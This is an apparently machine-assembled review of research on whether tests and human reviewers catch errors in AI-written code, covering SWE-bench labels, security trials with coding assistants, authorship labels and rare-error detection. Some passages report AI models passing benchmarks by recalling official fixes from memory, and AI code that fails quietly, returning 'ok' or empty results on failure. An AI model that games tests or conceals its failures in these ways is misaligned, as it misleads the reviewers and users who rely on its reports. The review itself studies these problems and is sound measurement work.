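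In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked the labels of 90 Django patches against written rules to examine how common such cases are. The stronger tests had rejected 60 of the patches and accepted 30. Eight of the rejected patches were correct. Seven of these had failed because the test checked an incidental detail of the official fix, and one because the test was broken. Three of the accepted patches were wrong, so the stronger tests miss errors too.

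That left 55 wrong patches. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue required the behaviour that the failing test checks. The model answered yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had failed no test. The stronger tests reject about 17% of passing Django patches. If the proportions in this sample held for all of those rejected patches, fewer than 2% of passing patches would clearly fail something that the issue asked for. This is a rough estimate, because the sample included only one patch per issue and no person repeated the AI's classification.

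A behaviour that the issue doesn't mention can still matter, because people who report a bug rarely list every input that should keep working. A maintainer would probably want to know that a patch prints invalid Python. The 19.78% is best read as the share of passing patches that a test can show to behave differently from the official fix. Some of these patches are harmless alternatives, and others contain errors that an ordinary review would miss. AI reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

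### Models released since

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study on newer models. The most recent model in it is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* noted that the enthusiasm for coding agents in early 2026 centred on later models. Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, pointed out that gaps of this size can close quickly when capabilities double every few months.

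METR's data provide little evidence on whether that has happened. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference is only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* found that a flat line predicts the merge rates better than a rising one, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are too few to support that conclusion. A reply to the article also suggested that the trend is flat partly because METR did not test each company's flagship model throughout.

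The nearest successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks that Cognition released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped build it, and a solution fails if it breaks any rule that a maintainer would block a merge over. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggle with it. FrontierCode scores solutions against criteria set in advance, whereas METR had maintainers judge each patch without knowing its author. Cognition sells coding agents, so it has an interest in how the field measures them.

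Yu and colleagues repeated their method on a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which includes code in four programming languages. On a sample of 150 problems, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Those patches were also from 2025. Shen and colleagues later counted the published verdicts for 39 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that the stronger tests rejected 18.6% of passing patches, but they ran no new tests on 2026 models.

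SWE-bench Verified is also becoming less suitable for such a repeat. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI wanted successors that assess code quality and involve human reviewers. Newer models may remember the answers. When Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the text of each issue, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue text. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced all of those lines. A model that recalls the official fix can pass both the original tests and the stronger ones, so a lower error rate on these problems would not show that it makes fewer hidden errors in code it has never seen.

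## Experiments in which people accepted insecure or incorrect code

Automated tests and human readers miss different errors, so measuring what people miss requires an experiment in which researchers can establish which code is wrong. The first such randomized trials with AI coding assistants took place in 2022 and dealt with security.

### Five security tasks, with and without an assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people up to two hours to solve a set of short programming problems. Some could question an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and copy its answers. The rest had no assistant, and everyone could search the internet. After exclusions, the assistant group had 33 people and the control group had 14. Of these 47 people, two-thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and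 15% wrote code professionally.

The analysis covers five tasks:

- encrypt and decrypt a message with a given key
- sign a message, so that others can verify who sent it
- open a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir, the same request as in OpenAI's example of a subtle error
- add a student's name and age to a database
- write a function in C that turns 7000000 into "7,000,000"

Two raters judged separately whether each answer worked and whether it was secure. The table below gives percentages, calculated from Perry and colleagues' results, of all answers in each group. The assistant group comes first and the control group second. Answers that were partly secure, blank or impossible to classify make up the rest.

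| Task | Secure | Insecure | Worked but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt | 21 / 43 | 52 / 14 | 36 / 7 |
| Sign a message | 3 / 21 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Open files in one folder | 12 / 29 | 73 / 50 | 30 / 7 |
| Add to a database | 36 / 50 | 36 / 21 | 27 / 21 |
| Format a number in C | 21 / 14 | 33 / 43 | 3 / 0 |

The assistant group had a smaller share of secure answers than the control group on every task except the one in C. The last column is the most relevant here because a working but insecure answer resembles a plausible but wrong patch. On the encryption, file and database tasks together, 31 of the assistant group's 54 working answers were insecure, compared with 5 of the control group's 25.

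One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added that it should refuse files outside `/safedir`. The assistant returned code that checks whether the path starts with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. Because ".." means "go up one level", a path such as `/safedir/../private` passes that check but leads outside the folder. Perry and colleagues observed that people who got this right tended to know about the problem already or find it by searching the web, which people with an assistant may do less.

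Other participants checked the assistant's work and still missed the flaw. On the signing task, one person received code with a missing import, worked out the cause from the error message, fixed it and wrote tests. The person submitted the answer when the tests passed, but the tests checked only that the code worked, and the signature was insecure. On the C task, another person's tests did not reveal that the program had set aside too little memory for its result.

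Many of these flaws, such as the injection flaws in the database answers, would be obvious to a specialist. But many people using the assistants in 2022 already had trouble seeing the errors, so we can't assume that users once caught most of an assistant's mistakes.

### How strong the result is

The control group had only 14 people, so each person's answer shifts its percentages by about seven points. The evidence is strongest for the encryption task, where 17 of 33 people with the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of 14 without it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

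The database result is much weaker than its reported p-value of 0.041 suggests. Perry and colleagues state in their text that 7% of the control group, one person, wrote code open to injection, but their table adds up to 21%, or three people. The reported p-value matches one person. With three, the same test gives about 0.31, which is no evidence of a difference.

Perry and colleagues also fitted a regression, a statistical model that tries to separate the assistant's effect from those of security training, student status and years of programming. Across all five tasks, the estimated odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.28 to 1.02, which just includes no effect (p = 0.056). The assistant's effect was not significant on any single task once they corrected for running several regressions. Their summary that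 the assistant group wrote "significantly less secure code" therefore rests on simpler tests of individual tasks. The assistant probably did make answers less secure, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Confidence in insecure answers

After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. The assistant group's average rating was higher than the control group's on all five tasks. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, the average security rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the second average is based on only two people.

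People who wrote insecure answers with the assistant trusted its security more than people who wrote secure ones. Their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5 on the file task, and 3.53 and 1.0 on the signing task. The averages for secure answers come from very few people, because only four people with the assistant wrote a secure file function and only one wrote a secure signature. The pattern appeared on every task, which makes it more credible than any of these averages alone, but it does not show that distrust led to secure answers. Distrust may have made people check harder, or people who knew the security rules may have seen the assistant break them.

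Security experience helped on some tasks. Those who had it copied 9% of the assistant's outputs on the encryption task and 7% on the database task, compared with 22% and 25% for everyone else. On the signing and file tasks, the two groups copied at nearly the same rate. General security experience may not help much if a reviewer does not know the specific rule the code breaks.

Perry and colleagues counted flaws in the answers people handed in, including some that came from the participants' own code or from the internet. Their results are closer to an escape rate than a catch rate, which would require knowing how many flawed suggestions each person saw and how many they rejected or repaired.

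### A linked list in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found much less harm. They had 58 students write 11 functions in C for a shopping-list program that stores its items as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. In the assistant group, the editor suggested code completions from a smaller Codex model, which students could accept, edit or ignore. The researchers concluded that the assistant group produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's.

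The 10% figure is an upper bound, compatible with a small increase, no change or a decrease, but people often repeat it as an estimate. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a study of how software professionals think about security, summarises it as the assistant causing "only 10% more security bugs". Sandoval and colleagues overreach in the other direction by concluding from it that such assistants introduce no new security risks.

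They also traced the bugs in the assistant group's programs. About 63% were in code the students wrote themselves and 36% in suggestions they accepted. As with Belozerov and colleagues' counts, we would need to know how much code came from each source to tell which was buggier.

### Why the two results differ

The programming language accounts for some of the difference between the two studies' results. Sandoval and colleagues' study used only C, and the C task was the only one on which Perry and colleagues' assistant group did no worse on security. On that task, the assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly, so its flaws were less likely to reach the final answers.

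The kind of mistake probably matters more. The encryption and file tasks each depended on a fact that a participant might not know, and code written without it still ran. Many memory errors in C make a program crash or misbehave, which gives its author a reason to look again. Sandoval and colleagues' students also had two weeks, 12 supplied tests and earlier coursework in C, while Perry and colleagues' participants spent 11 to 14 minutes on most tasks. Together the studies suggest that an assistant does most harm when insecure code runs normally and the user doesn't know the rule it breaks. This explanation came after the results, and neither experiment tested it.

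Participants in both studies were mostly or entirely students, so the two populations differ less than one might expect from the results. Sandoval and colleagues recruited partly from an application security course, which may have made their students more alert than a typical class.

The studies also counted flaws differently. Perry and colleagues graded each whole answer, so an answer with one serious flaw got the same grade as an answer with five. Sandoval and colleagues searched each program for bugs, both manually and with automated tools, and asked whether the assistant raised the bug rate by more than a margin they considered acceptable. Researchers who set such a margin can reasonably report a small effect as good news, while researchers looking for any difference may report an effect of the same size as harm.

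### Newer assistants

Assistants have improved since 2022, so the results from that year are hard to apply to newer ones. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 repetition of an earlier test of code suggestions, in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. The test measured the tool's output and did not involve people judging it.

If someone repeated Perry and colleagues' database task with a recent model, the assistant would probably use a prepared statement without being asked, as the models in Theori's small applications usually did. Most participants would then submit a safe answer whether or not they knew what an injection flaw was. Measured security would improve, but the participants might be no better at rejecting a bad suggestion than the 2022 participants were. To find out, researchers would have to look only at the cases in which the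 assistant was wrong.

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 72 people who had taken a course in software requirements wrote a program with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. They wrote at least five tests of their own, confirmed that their code passed them, and then predicted how it would do on tests they could not see. The difference between the predicted and actual scores shows how much people overrate code that looks finished. This is a better measure of misplaced confidence than a rating scale because it doesn't depend on what each person thinks "secure" means. But everyone used the same assistant, and the groups differed in their tasks and in how explicit their specifications were, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model widens the difference.

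### Accepting or rejecting a proposed revision

In all of the experiments above, people wrote code with an assistant. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) studied a later step, when a reviewer decides whether a change should be merged. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment on a few lines of code, and someone can reply with a revised version that others accept or reject with a single action. Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a revision proposed this way.

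The experiment varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Each participant saw only one combination. Singh and colleagues also controlled for whether the revision was correct, which lets them sort the decisions as follows.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Revision is correct | Appropriate compliance | Under-compliance |
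| Revision is incorrect | Over-compliance | Appropriate compliance |

Over-compliance means accepting bad work, and under-compliance means rejecting good work. Recording both matters because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is of no use to the project. Someone who learns to be more suspicious may catch more errors only by rejecting more good work. Perry and colleagues' design could not separate suspicion from skill in this way.

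Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, a difference that was significant at the 5% level. Whether the label named a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no statistical support for the effect of complexity depending on the label.

If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, about 190 people could have wrongly accepted one, or 95 at each level of complexity. By a rough calculation, the two groups' acceptance rates would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to reach significance if people accepted about half of the wrong revisions, or by about 9 points if they accepted a tenth. On these assumptions, the observed effect of complexity was not trivial, although significant results from samples of this size tend to overstate the true effect.

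The finding about labels is weaker for the same reason. With 95 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. Detecting whether the label changes the effect of complexity would require a much larger sample, and Singh and colleagues describe any differences of that kind as preliminary. Their results make a large effect of the AI label on these decisions unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

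### Complex code and the four claims

More complex code can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, even if none of the four claims about the remaining errors is true. Developers who trust a better agent tend to give it harder work, and Apiiro's finding that AI users submit larger pull requests is consistent with this. If a team's reviewers start to miss more errors after it adopts a better agent, the team may conclude that the agent's errors have become subtler, when the cause is that the reviewers are reading more complicated code.

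Singh and colleagues expected this effect because complex code demands more mental effort and leaves reviewers less certain, so reviewers may rely on quick judgments and on the suggestion they were shown. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which reviewers reason just as carefully but are wrong more often because the problem is harder. The difference affects the remedy, because more time or a prompt to slow down could help reviewers who take shortcuts but would do less for those who don't understand the code.

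Reviewers' accounts of their own habits seem to conflict with the finding on labels. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had experience with both AI-written and human-written pull requests. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written work. If some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI pull request, compared with 19% for a human one. If people had behaved this way in Singh and colleagues' experiment, the AI label should have made them accept fewer revisions.

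Several things could explain the conflict. The experiment may have been too small to detect the extra caution. People may be less cautious about a revision of a few lines than about a whole pull request, especially when they can accept the revision with a single click. They may also describe how they would like to review code rather than how they do. Rahman and colleagues point out that experiments on authorship labels have given mixed results. Those experiments also used different code and different tasks.

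The survey also suggests why complexity could be a particular problem for AI-written code. About 55% of respondents named their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving an AI pull request, compared with 29% for a human one. That reasoning gets harder as code becomes more complex. Respondents also relied less on test coverage and on the author's track record and knowledge of the subsystem for AI pull requests than for human ones.

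### Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one

The experiments in which people wrote code used models that are now far behind today's best, and Codex was already old when agents began to submit whole pull requests. The tasks were also short and self-contained. A participant who spends 12 minutes on a function has no project history to draw on and no stake in what happens to the code. A maintainer knows the software better and has to keep the code working, but also has more to read and less time for each change, so it is hard to say whether maintainers would catch more or fewer errors than the participants did.

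Using professionals would make the results more realistic, but it would not be enough to test the claim. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. It measures how well they identified issues, how long they took and how confident they were, but it does not vary the source of the errors.

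Testing whether errors become harder to spot as models improve would require the same reviewers to judge errors from a weaker and a stronger model. Perry, Sandoval, Singh and their colleagues did not do this. Going by Rahman and colleagues' descriptions, neither did any of the eight related studies they compare with their own. METR came closer with its five models, but nobody checked the accepted patches for errors that the maintainers had missed.

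One practical difficulty is that a better model makes fewer errors to study. In the invented example in the opening section, reviewers caught 80% of the early model's errors and 54% of the later one's. An experiment would need about 50 wrong changes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. At the example's error rates, collecting that many would take about 210 changes from the early model and 1,000 from the later one.

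Researchers could avoid most of that reading by finding the wrong changes beforehand and mixing them with correct ones. They should use the same proportion for both models, so that the rarity of errors doesn't affect the comparison. Each reviewer should also see changes from both models, so that a strict or careless reviewer affects both results equally. The method for finding the wrong changes must catch errors that reviewers tend to miss, or the errors that are hardest to spot will be labeled as correct work.

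Detecting smaller effects would take far more data. An experiment would need nearly 300 wrong changes from each model to detect a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. If each participant made a single decision, as in Singh and colleagues' experiment, that would take almost 600 people, even if all of them saw a wrong change.

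## Whether clean style and authorship labels mislead reviewers

Reviewers can see how neat a change is, and often know whether a person or an AI wrote it, before they work out what it does. Either could affect how closely they read it.

### Why tidy code might hide errors

Programmers who are in a hurry, or who don't fully understand a problem, often leave signs of it in the code, such as vague names, missing comments or an oddly arranged condition. Reviewers learn to slow down when they see them. If a language model writes tidy code whether or not the code is correct, tidiness no longer helps reviewers tell correct changes from incorrect ones, and those who still rely on it will skim past errors.

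An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes that people write contain a bug, and that 60% of the buggy changes are untidy, compared with 20% of the correct ones. A reviewer who reads only the untidy changes closely reads 24 of them, which include 6 of the 10 bugs, so 4 bugs get through. Now suppose an agent makes only 5 bugs per 100 changes, but just 5% of its changes are untidy, buggy or not. The same reviewer reads 5 changes closely and will usually find none of the bugs, so on average nearly 5 get through. Slightly more bugs get through than before, even though the agent makes half as many.

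This can happen even if the agent's code is untidy. If 60% of both its buggy and its correct changes were untidy, the reviewer would read 60 changes to reach 3 of the 5 bugs, which is no better than picking changes at random. Untidiness is a useful warning only if it is more common in buggy changes than in correct ones.

Research from before coding agents links untidy code to bugs. Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, built a readability score from the ratings of 120 people and found that it correlated with defect reports from automated tools. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, measured how surprising the code in 10 Java projects was to a statistical language model. Buggy code was more surprising on average, and became less so when developers fixed it. These are only correlations, since a hard problem could produce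 both awkward code and bugs. Neither study shows how much reviewers rely on such signs.

The finding about surprising code may apply differently to AI agents. Agents are language models and tend to write code that is probable given what came before, so their bugs may be less surprising than people's. This is an inference, since Ray and colleagues studied code written before such agents existed.

The evidence that reviewers relax when code looks good comes mostly from their own accounts. Agarwal and colleagues quote one practitioner who wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". They also propose that distrust works against this effect, because reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely, and people may become more distrustful after seeing a tool give different answers to the same request. If so, tidy code would mislead newcomers to AI tools more than it misleads experienced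 users.

### A function that hides its failures

This function reads a customer's orders from a file:

```
def load_orders(path):
    """Return the customer's orders."""
    try:
        with open(path) as file:
            return json.load(file)
    except Exception:
        return []
```

The function has clear names, a comment explaining its purpose, and what looks like careful error handling. But `except Exception` catches almost every error, and the function then returns an empty list. If the file is missing or damaged, the rest of the program gets the same result as it would for a customer who has never ordered anything. A billing program would send no bill and report no problem, and a test that uses a valid file would pass without revealing the mistake.

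Without the last two lines and the `try`, the program would stop with an error message, and someone would look into it. The shorter version seems less careful but is safer for billing. Returning an empty list would be fine for recent searches, where a failure does little harm, so the reviewer has to know what the result is for.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that AI-written code tends to fail quietly. He calls the missing property "failure truthfulness", meaning that a program accurately reports whether it succeeded. In his example, a function that fails to save data writes a warning to a log but still returns the status "ok".

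Parris built a scanner with 13 automated checks for such patterns and ran it on 955 files from AI agents' pull requests and 955 human-written files. He matched the two sets by language and file size and took at most four human files from any one project. The AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings each and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 2.27 in Python, 1.86 in JavaScript and 1.42 in TypeScript.

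The difference was clearest in exception handling, which includes catch-all code like the function above. The AI files failed that check 263 times, 42% more than the human files, which failed it 185 times. An earlier pilot with 300 files in each set also found 42% more failures in the AI files (61 against 43). The two sets were about equal on several other checks, and the human files did worse on supervising background tasks. A scanner biased against the style of AI code would probably have found more problems in the AI files on every check.

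These are counts of patterns, not confirmed defects, and Parris acknowledges that some are deliberate. He also designed the checks around a problem he had noticed in his own AI-assisted projects. The scanner counts every hit, so a few files can change the results considerably. In the pilot, one file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript. Python showed almost no difference in the pilot but the largest ratio in the later comparison.

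Parris's measurements therefore support the claim that AI code has moderately more quiet failures than human code. His explanation is that training on human ratings penalises a crash more than a wrong result, but he did not test this, and he lists a comparison of models before and after such training as future work. He also did not measure whether reviewers miss these failures, which are common in the human files too. A simple rule can find a catch-all handler, so reviewers who run such a check have less need to spot one by eye.

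### Comments and the adoption of AI code

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments, one element of tidy style, affect how much AI code people use. They recruited people with JavaScript experience through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and excluded those who put in little effort or seemed to have sought outside help. Of the remaining 173, about 46% were IT professionals and 31% were students in related fields.

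Each person first spent up to ten minutes solving a short programming problem alone. They then received a GPT-4 solution, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked to revise their own. The researchers calculated an adoption score by comparing the final code with the AI solution. The score combined a count of identical lines with a comparison of the sequence of code elements, which still matches if someone renames a variable. Both measures ignored comments, so copying them did not raise the score.

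People who saw comments adopted more of the AI code. Their combined score was 0.336 higher, or about a third of a standard deviation if the score has the usual scaling (p = 0.027). The difference was similar (0.354) after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and attitudes to AI. The result is statistically significant but not by much, and the paper's p-value for the whole model, 0.46, seems to be a misprint for 0.046.

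Programming expertise had no significant effect on adoption, and it did not change the effect of comments. This is limited evidence, because the sample of 173 people may have been too small to detect a modest difference between novices and experts, and the expertise score was based on self-reports.

Every AI solution in the experiment was correct, so people who adopted more AI code were making a good choice. Comments may have helped them understand the code, which is a sound reason to use it. The experiment can't show whether comments would also lead people to adopt wrong code. They might, because Börstler and Paech, whom Li and colleagues cite, found that comments made code seem more readable whether or not the comments were any good.

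Li and colleagues recommend that makers of coding tools include comments to encourage adoption. If comments raise the adoption of right and wrong code alike, following that advice would also let more errors through. Repeating the experiment with a bug in half of the solutions would settle this, as long as the researchers also recorded how often people rejected the correct ones.

### Labels that say an AI wrote the code

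*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) changed only the apparent author of the code and kept its style the same. Thirty-two software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before late 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet in wide use. In two of the files each participant saw, a label attributed one or two sections to an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same sections without labels.

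Khojah and colleagues used a camera to track how long each participant's gaze rested on each section and how far it jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer when it took some effort to read, but the label made little difference on very short or simple sections. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line section and about 5 seconds (a third) longer on a six-line section with nested conditions. The length of their eye jumps did not change, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time without being more thorough.

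That conclusion assumes that jump length measures thoroughness. Someone who reads a function twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length, but most people would call the second reading extra care. A better measure would be whether participants found more errors. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but chose not to score whether participants found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time was useful.

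The label also included the prompt, not just the author's name. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some of them looked back and forth between it and the code to see if they matched. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from checking the code against the prompt, and a label without a prompt might have a smaller effect.

Interviews afterwards suggest that labels change what some reviewers look for. Twenty participants said they reviewed all the code the same way. The other twelve used different criteria for labelled code, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected its logic to be sound and looked for problems of quality and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If AI code is often tidy but has faulty logic, the more trusting reviewers are looking for the wrong kind of problem.

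One participant, a game developer, said that strangely complex code would seem suspicious if an AI had written it, but that the developer would assume there was a reason for the same code if a person had written it. This reviewer took oddness in human code partly as a sign that the author had thought about it, which is the opposite of what the argument about tidy code assumes.

Earlier experiments also found that authorship labels changed behaviour. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from GitHub Copilot. According to Rahman and colleagues, students who knew that an AI had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. Huang and colleagues told 37 students that a man, a woman or a machine had written each change, and the students accepted fewer of the changes labelled as machine-written. The difference was small, and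 the code came from an automated repair tool that predates language models. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found no statistically supported response to an AI label.

These experiments suggest that authorship labels make reviewers somewhat more careful and rarely make them less careful. The evidence that labels help reviewers catch errors is limited because it comes mainly from 28 students who were repairing code, not deciding whether to merge it.

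Practitioners report a stronger effect on their own reviewing. Most respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey said they demand more evidence for AI-authored changes, and 64.9% said they start with less trust in them. They also reported putting more weight on inspecting the tests and running the code themselves, and being more likely to rewrite part of the logic to check it. Unclear ownership would lead 29.3% to pause their review of an AI change, compared with 14.6% for a human one.

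Reviewers who distrust AI code in general could still be misled by tidy style. The survey asked about AI changes as a category, whereas the supposed effect happens while someone reads a particular function that seems fine. A reviewer could sincerely demand more evidence for AI code and still decide that this function meets that standard. Respondents wrote that plausible code is difficult to validate without reliable knowledge of the project.

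Outside experiments, reviewers often have no label. The survey covers changes that reviewers already believe are AI-authored. Reviewers may trust an unlabeled AI change as they would a colleague's, and if most changes carry the label, reviewers can't use it to decide which ones need the most attention.

### Whether AI code is tidy

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) suggests that AI code is less tidy than human code. It compares 320 open-source pull requests that AI helped write with 150 that people apparently wrote alone. The AI-assisted ones averaged 10.83 issues and the others 6.45, the same 1.7 ratio that LeadDev quotes. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI-assisted group, the largest difference in the comparison. Formatting problems were 2.66 times as common, and inconsistent names nearly twice as common.

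CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, advises companies to buy it, and sorted the issues using its own categories. It also had to guess who wrote each pull request, and it counted those with no sign of AI as human. The human group may therefore include some AI code, which would tend to make the differences look smaller than they are. The figures are per pull request, not per line, so if the AI-assisted requests were larger, they would have more issues of every kind even if the code was no worse.

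A larger academic comparison, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller differences. The study compared 19,816 files in which developers had credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, with 36,467 human files from the same projects and in the same languages, of similar length where possible.

| | AI files | Human files |
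|---|---|---|
| Share of lines that are comments | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Share of lines that are blank | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| Statements per function | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Average deepest nesting per function | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Share of lines duplicated elsewhere | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Errors flagged per 1,000 lines | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| High-severity security alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.93 | 0.46 |

The AI functions were longer and more spread out than the human ones, but they had no more comments. They duplicated less code, which is usually a good sign, but had deeper nesting, which usually isn't. On this evidence, AI code isn't clearly neater or messier than human code. The scanner flagged errors at almost the same rate in both, but it raised high-severity security alerts at twice the rate in the AI code.

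Mao and colleagues found the AI files by searching for comments that mention an AI tool. Developers who credit a tool may also comment more than others, and they may have edited the code before saving it. Some of the files labelled human may also contain uncredited AI code. None of the measures in the table covers whether names are clear or whether the code follows the project's conventions, both of which CodeRabbit counted.

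CodeRabbit writes that AI code "often looks consistent but violates local patterns around naming, clarity, and structure", which may reconcile its figures with the complaint that AI code looks too good. A function can look neat on its own but not fit its project, for example because it uses different names for the same things or rebuilds something the project already has. A maintainer would notice this, but a newcomer would not. METR's maintainers, who knew their projects well, often rejected passing patches over quality.

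This would make tidy code most dangerous for reviewers who know the project least, such as developers who accept an agent's work in an unfamiliar part of the code. The danger may also grow as models learn to follow each project's conventions. METR's maintainers complained less about the quality of patches from Claude 4.5 Sonnet than of those from earlier models, so newer models may leave maintainers fewer signs of this kind. The data from CodeRabbit and from Mao and colleagues go no further than 2025, so they can't show whether that has continued.

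Even if CodeRabbit's figures are right, they don't refute the argument about tidy code. They show that AI-assisted pull requests have more readability problems and 75% more logic and correctness problems, but not whether the same pull requests have both. If the untidy ones are also buggier, untidiness is still a useful warning in AI code. If readability problems are spread evenly across correct and buggy changes, reviewers get more warnings but learn less from each. CodeRabbit could check this with its existing data by comparing the rate of logic errors in AI-assisted pull requests with and without readability problems, adjusting for size.

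## How people check when errors are rare

Reviewers also decide how closely to read a change based on how often earlier ones were wrong. If an agent's last 50 changes were all correct, most people will read the next one less carefully. This is partly psychological, since people miss rare things more often when searching for them and watch a machine less when it is reliable. It is also partly a sensible use of time, because a check that rarely finds anything is worth fewer minutes. Both effects lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, even if the kinds of errors stay the same.

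### Searching for rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, forbidden items in baggage and cancers in medical images.

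The miss rate quadrupled, but there were only a fiftieth as many tools to miss. In 1,000 pictures, people would miss 35 tools if 500 were present and 3 if 10 were present. The claim about attention can therefore be true even while the number of missed errors falls by more than 90%.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Twenty people searched for tools among other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without this key missed 10% of tools when half of the displays had one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. Those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. People had got used to answering "no", and often realised a moment too late that they had seen a tool.

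Someone who approves a pull request after several minutes of reading is unlikely to make that kind of slip. But the correction key may not have removed the whole effect, since misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people in each group the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real rise. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, an explanation that would apply more readily to code review. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time.

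In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

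The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made them less careful. The readers also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% compared with 20%), although the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the effect may therefore be a change in how much evidence people require before they report a problem, rather than in how well they can see it. A code reviewer who needs stronger evidence before questioning a trusted agent's work would likewise miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

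Errors of one type can be rare even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%. The items differed in more than rarity, so some of the gap may be due to how easy they were to recognise. Still, a reviewer who often finds clumsy code in an agent's pull requests may encounter a missing ownership check in only one of several hundred, and could stay alert to the first problem while missing the second.

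### A field experiment on rare cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested ways to reduce such misses on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast, which in this task meant a cancerous cell. Two-thirds of the images each person saw were unlabelled, and 20% of those showed blasts. Participants received feedback only on the other third, which had known answers.

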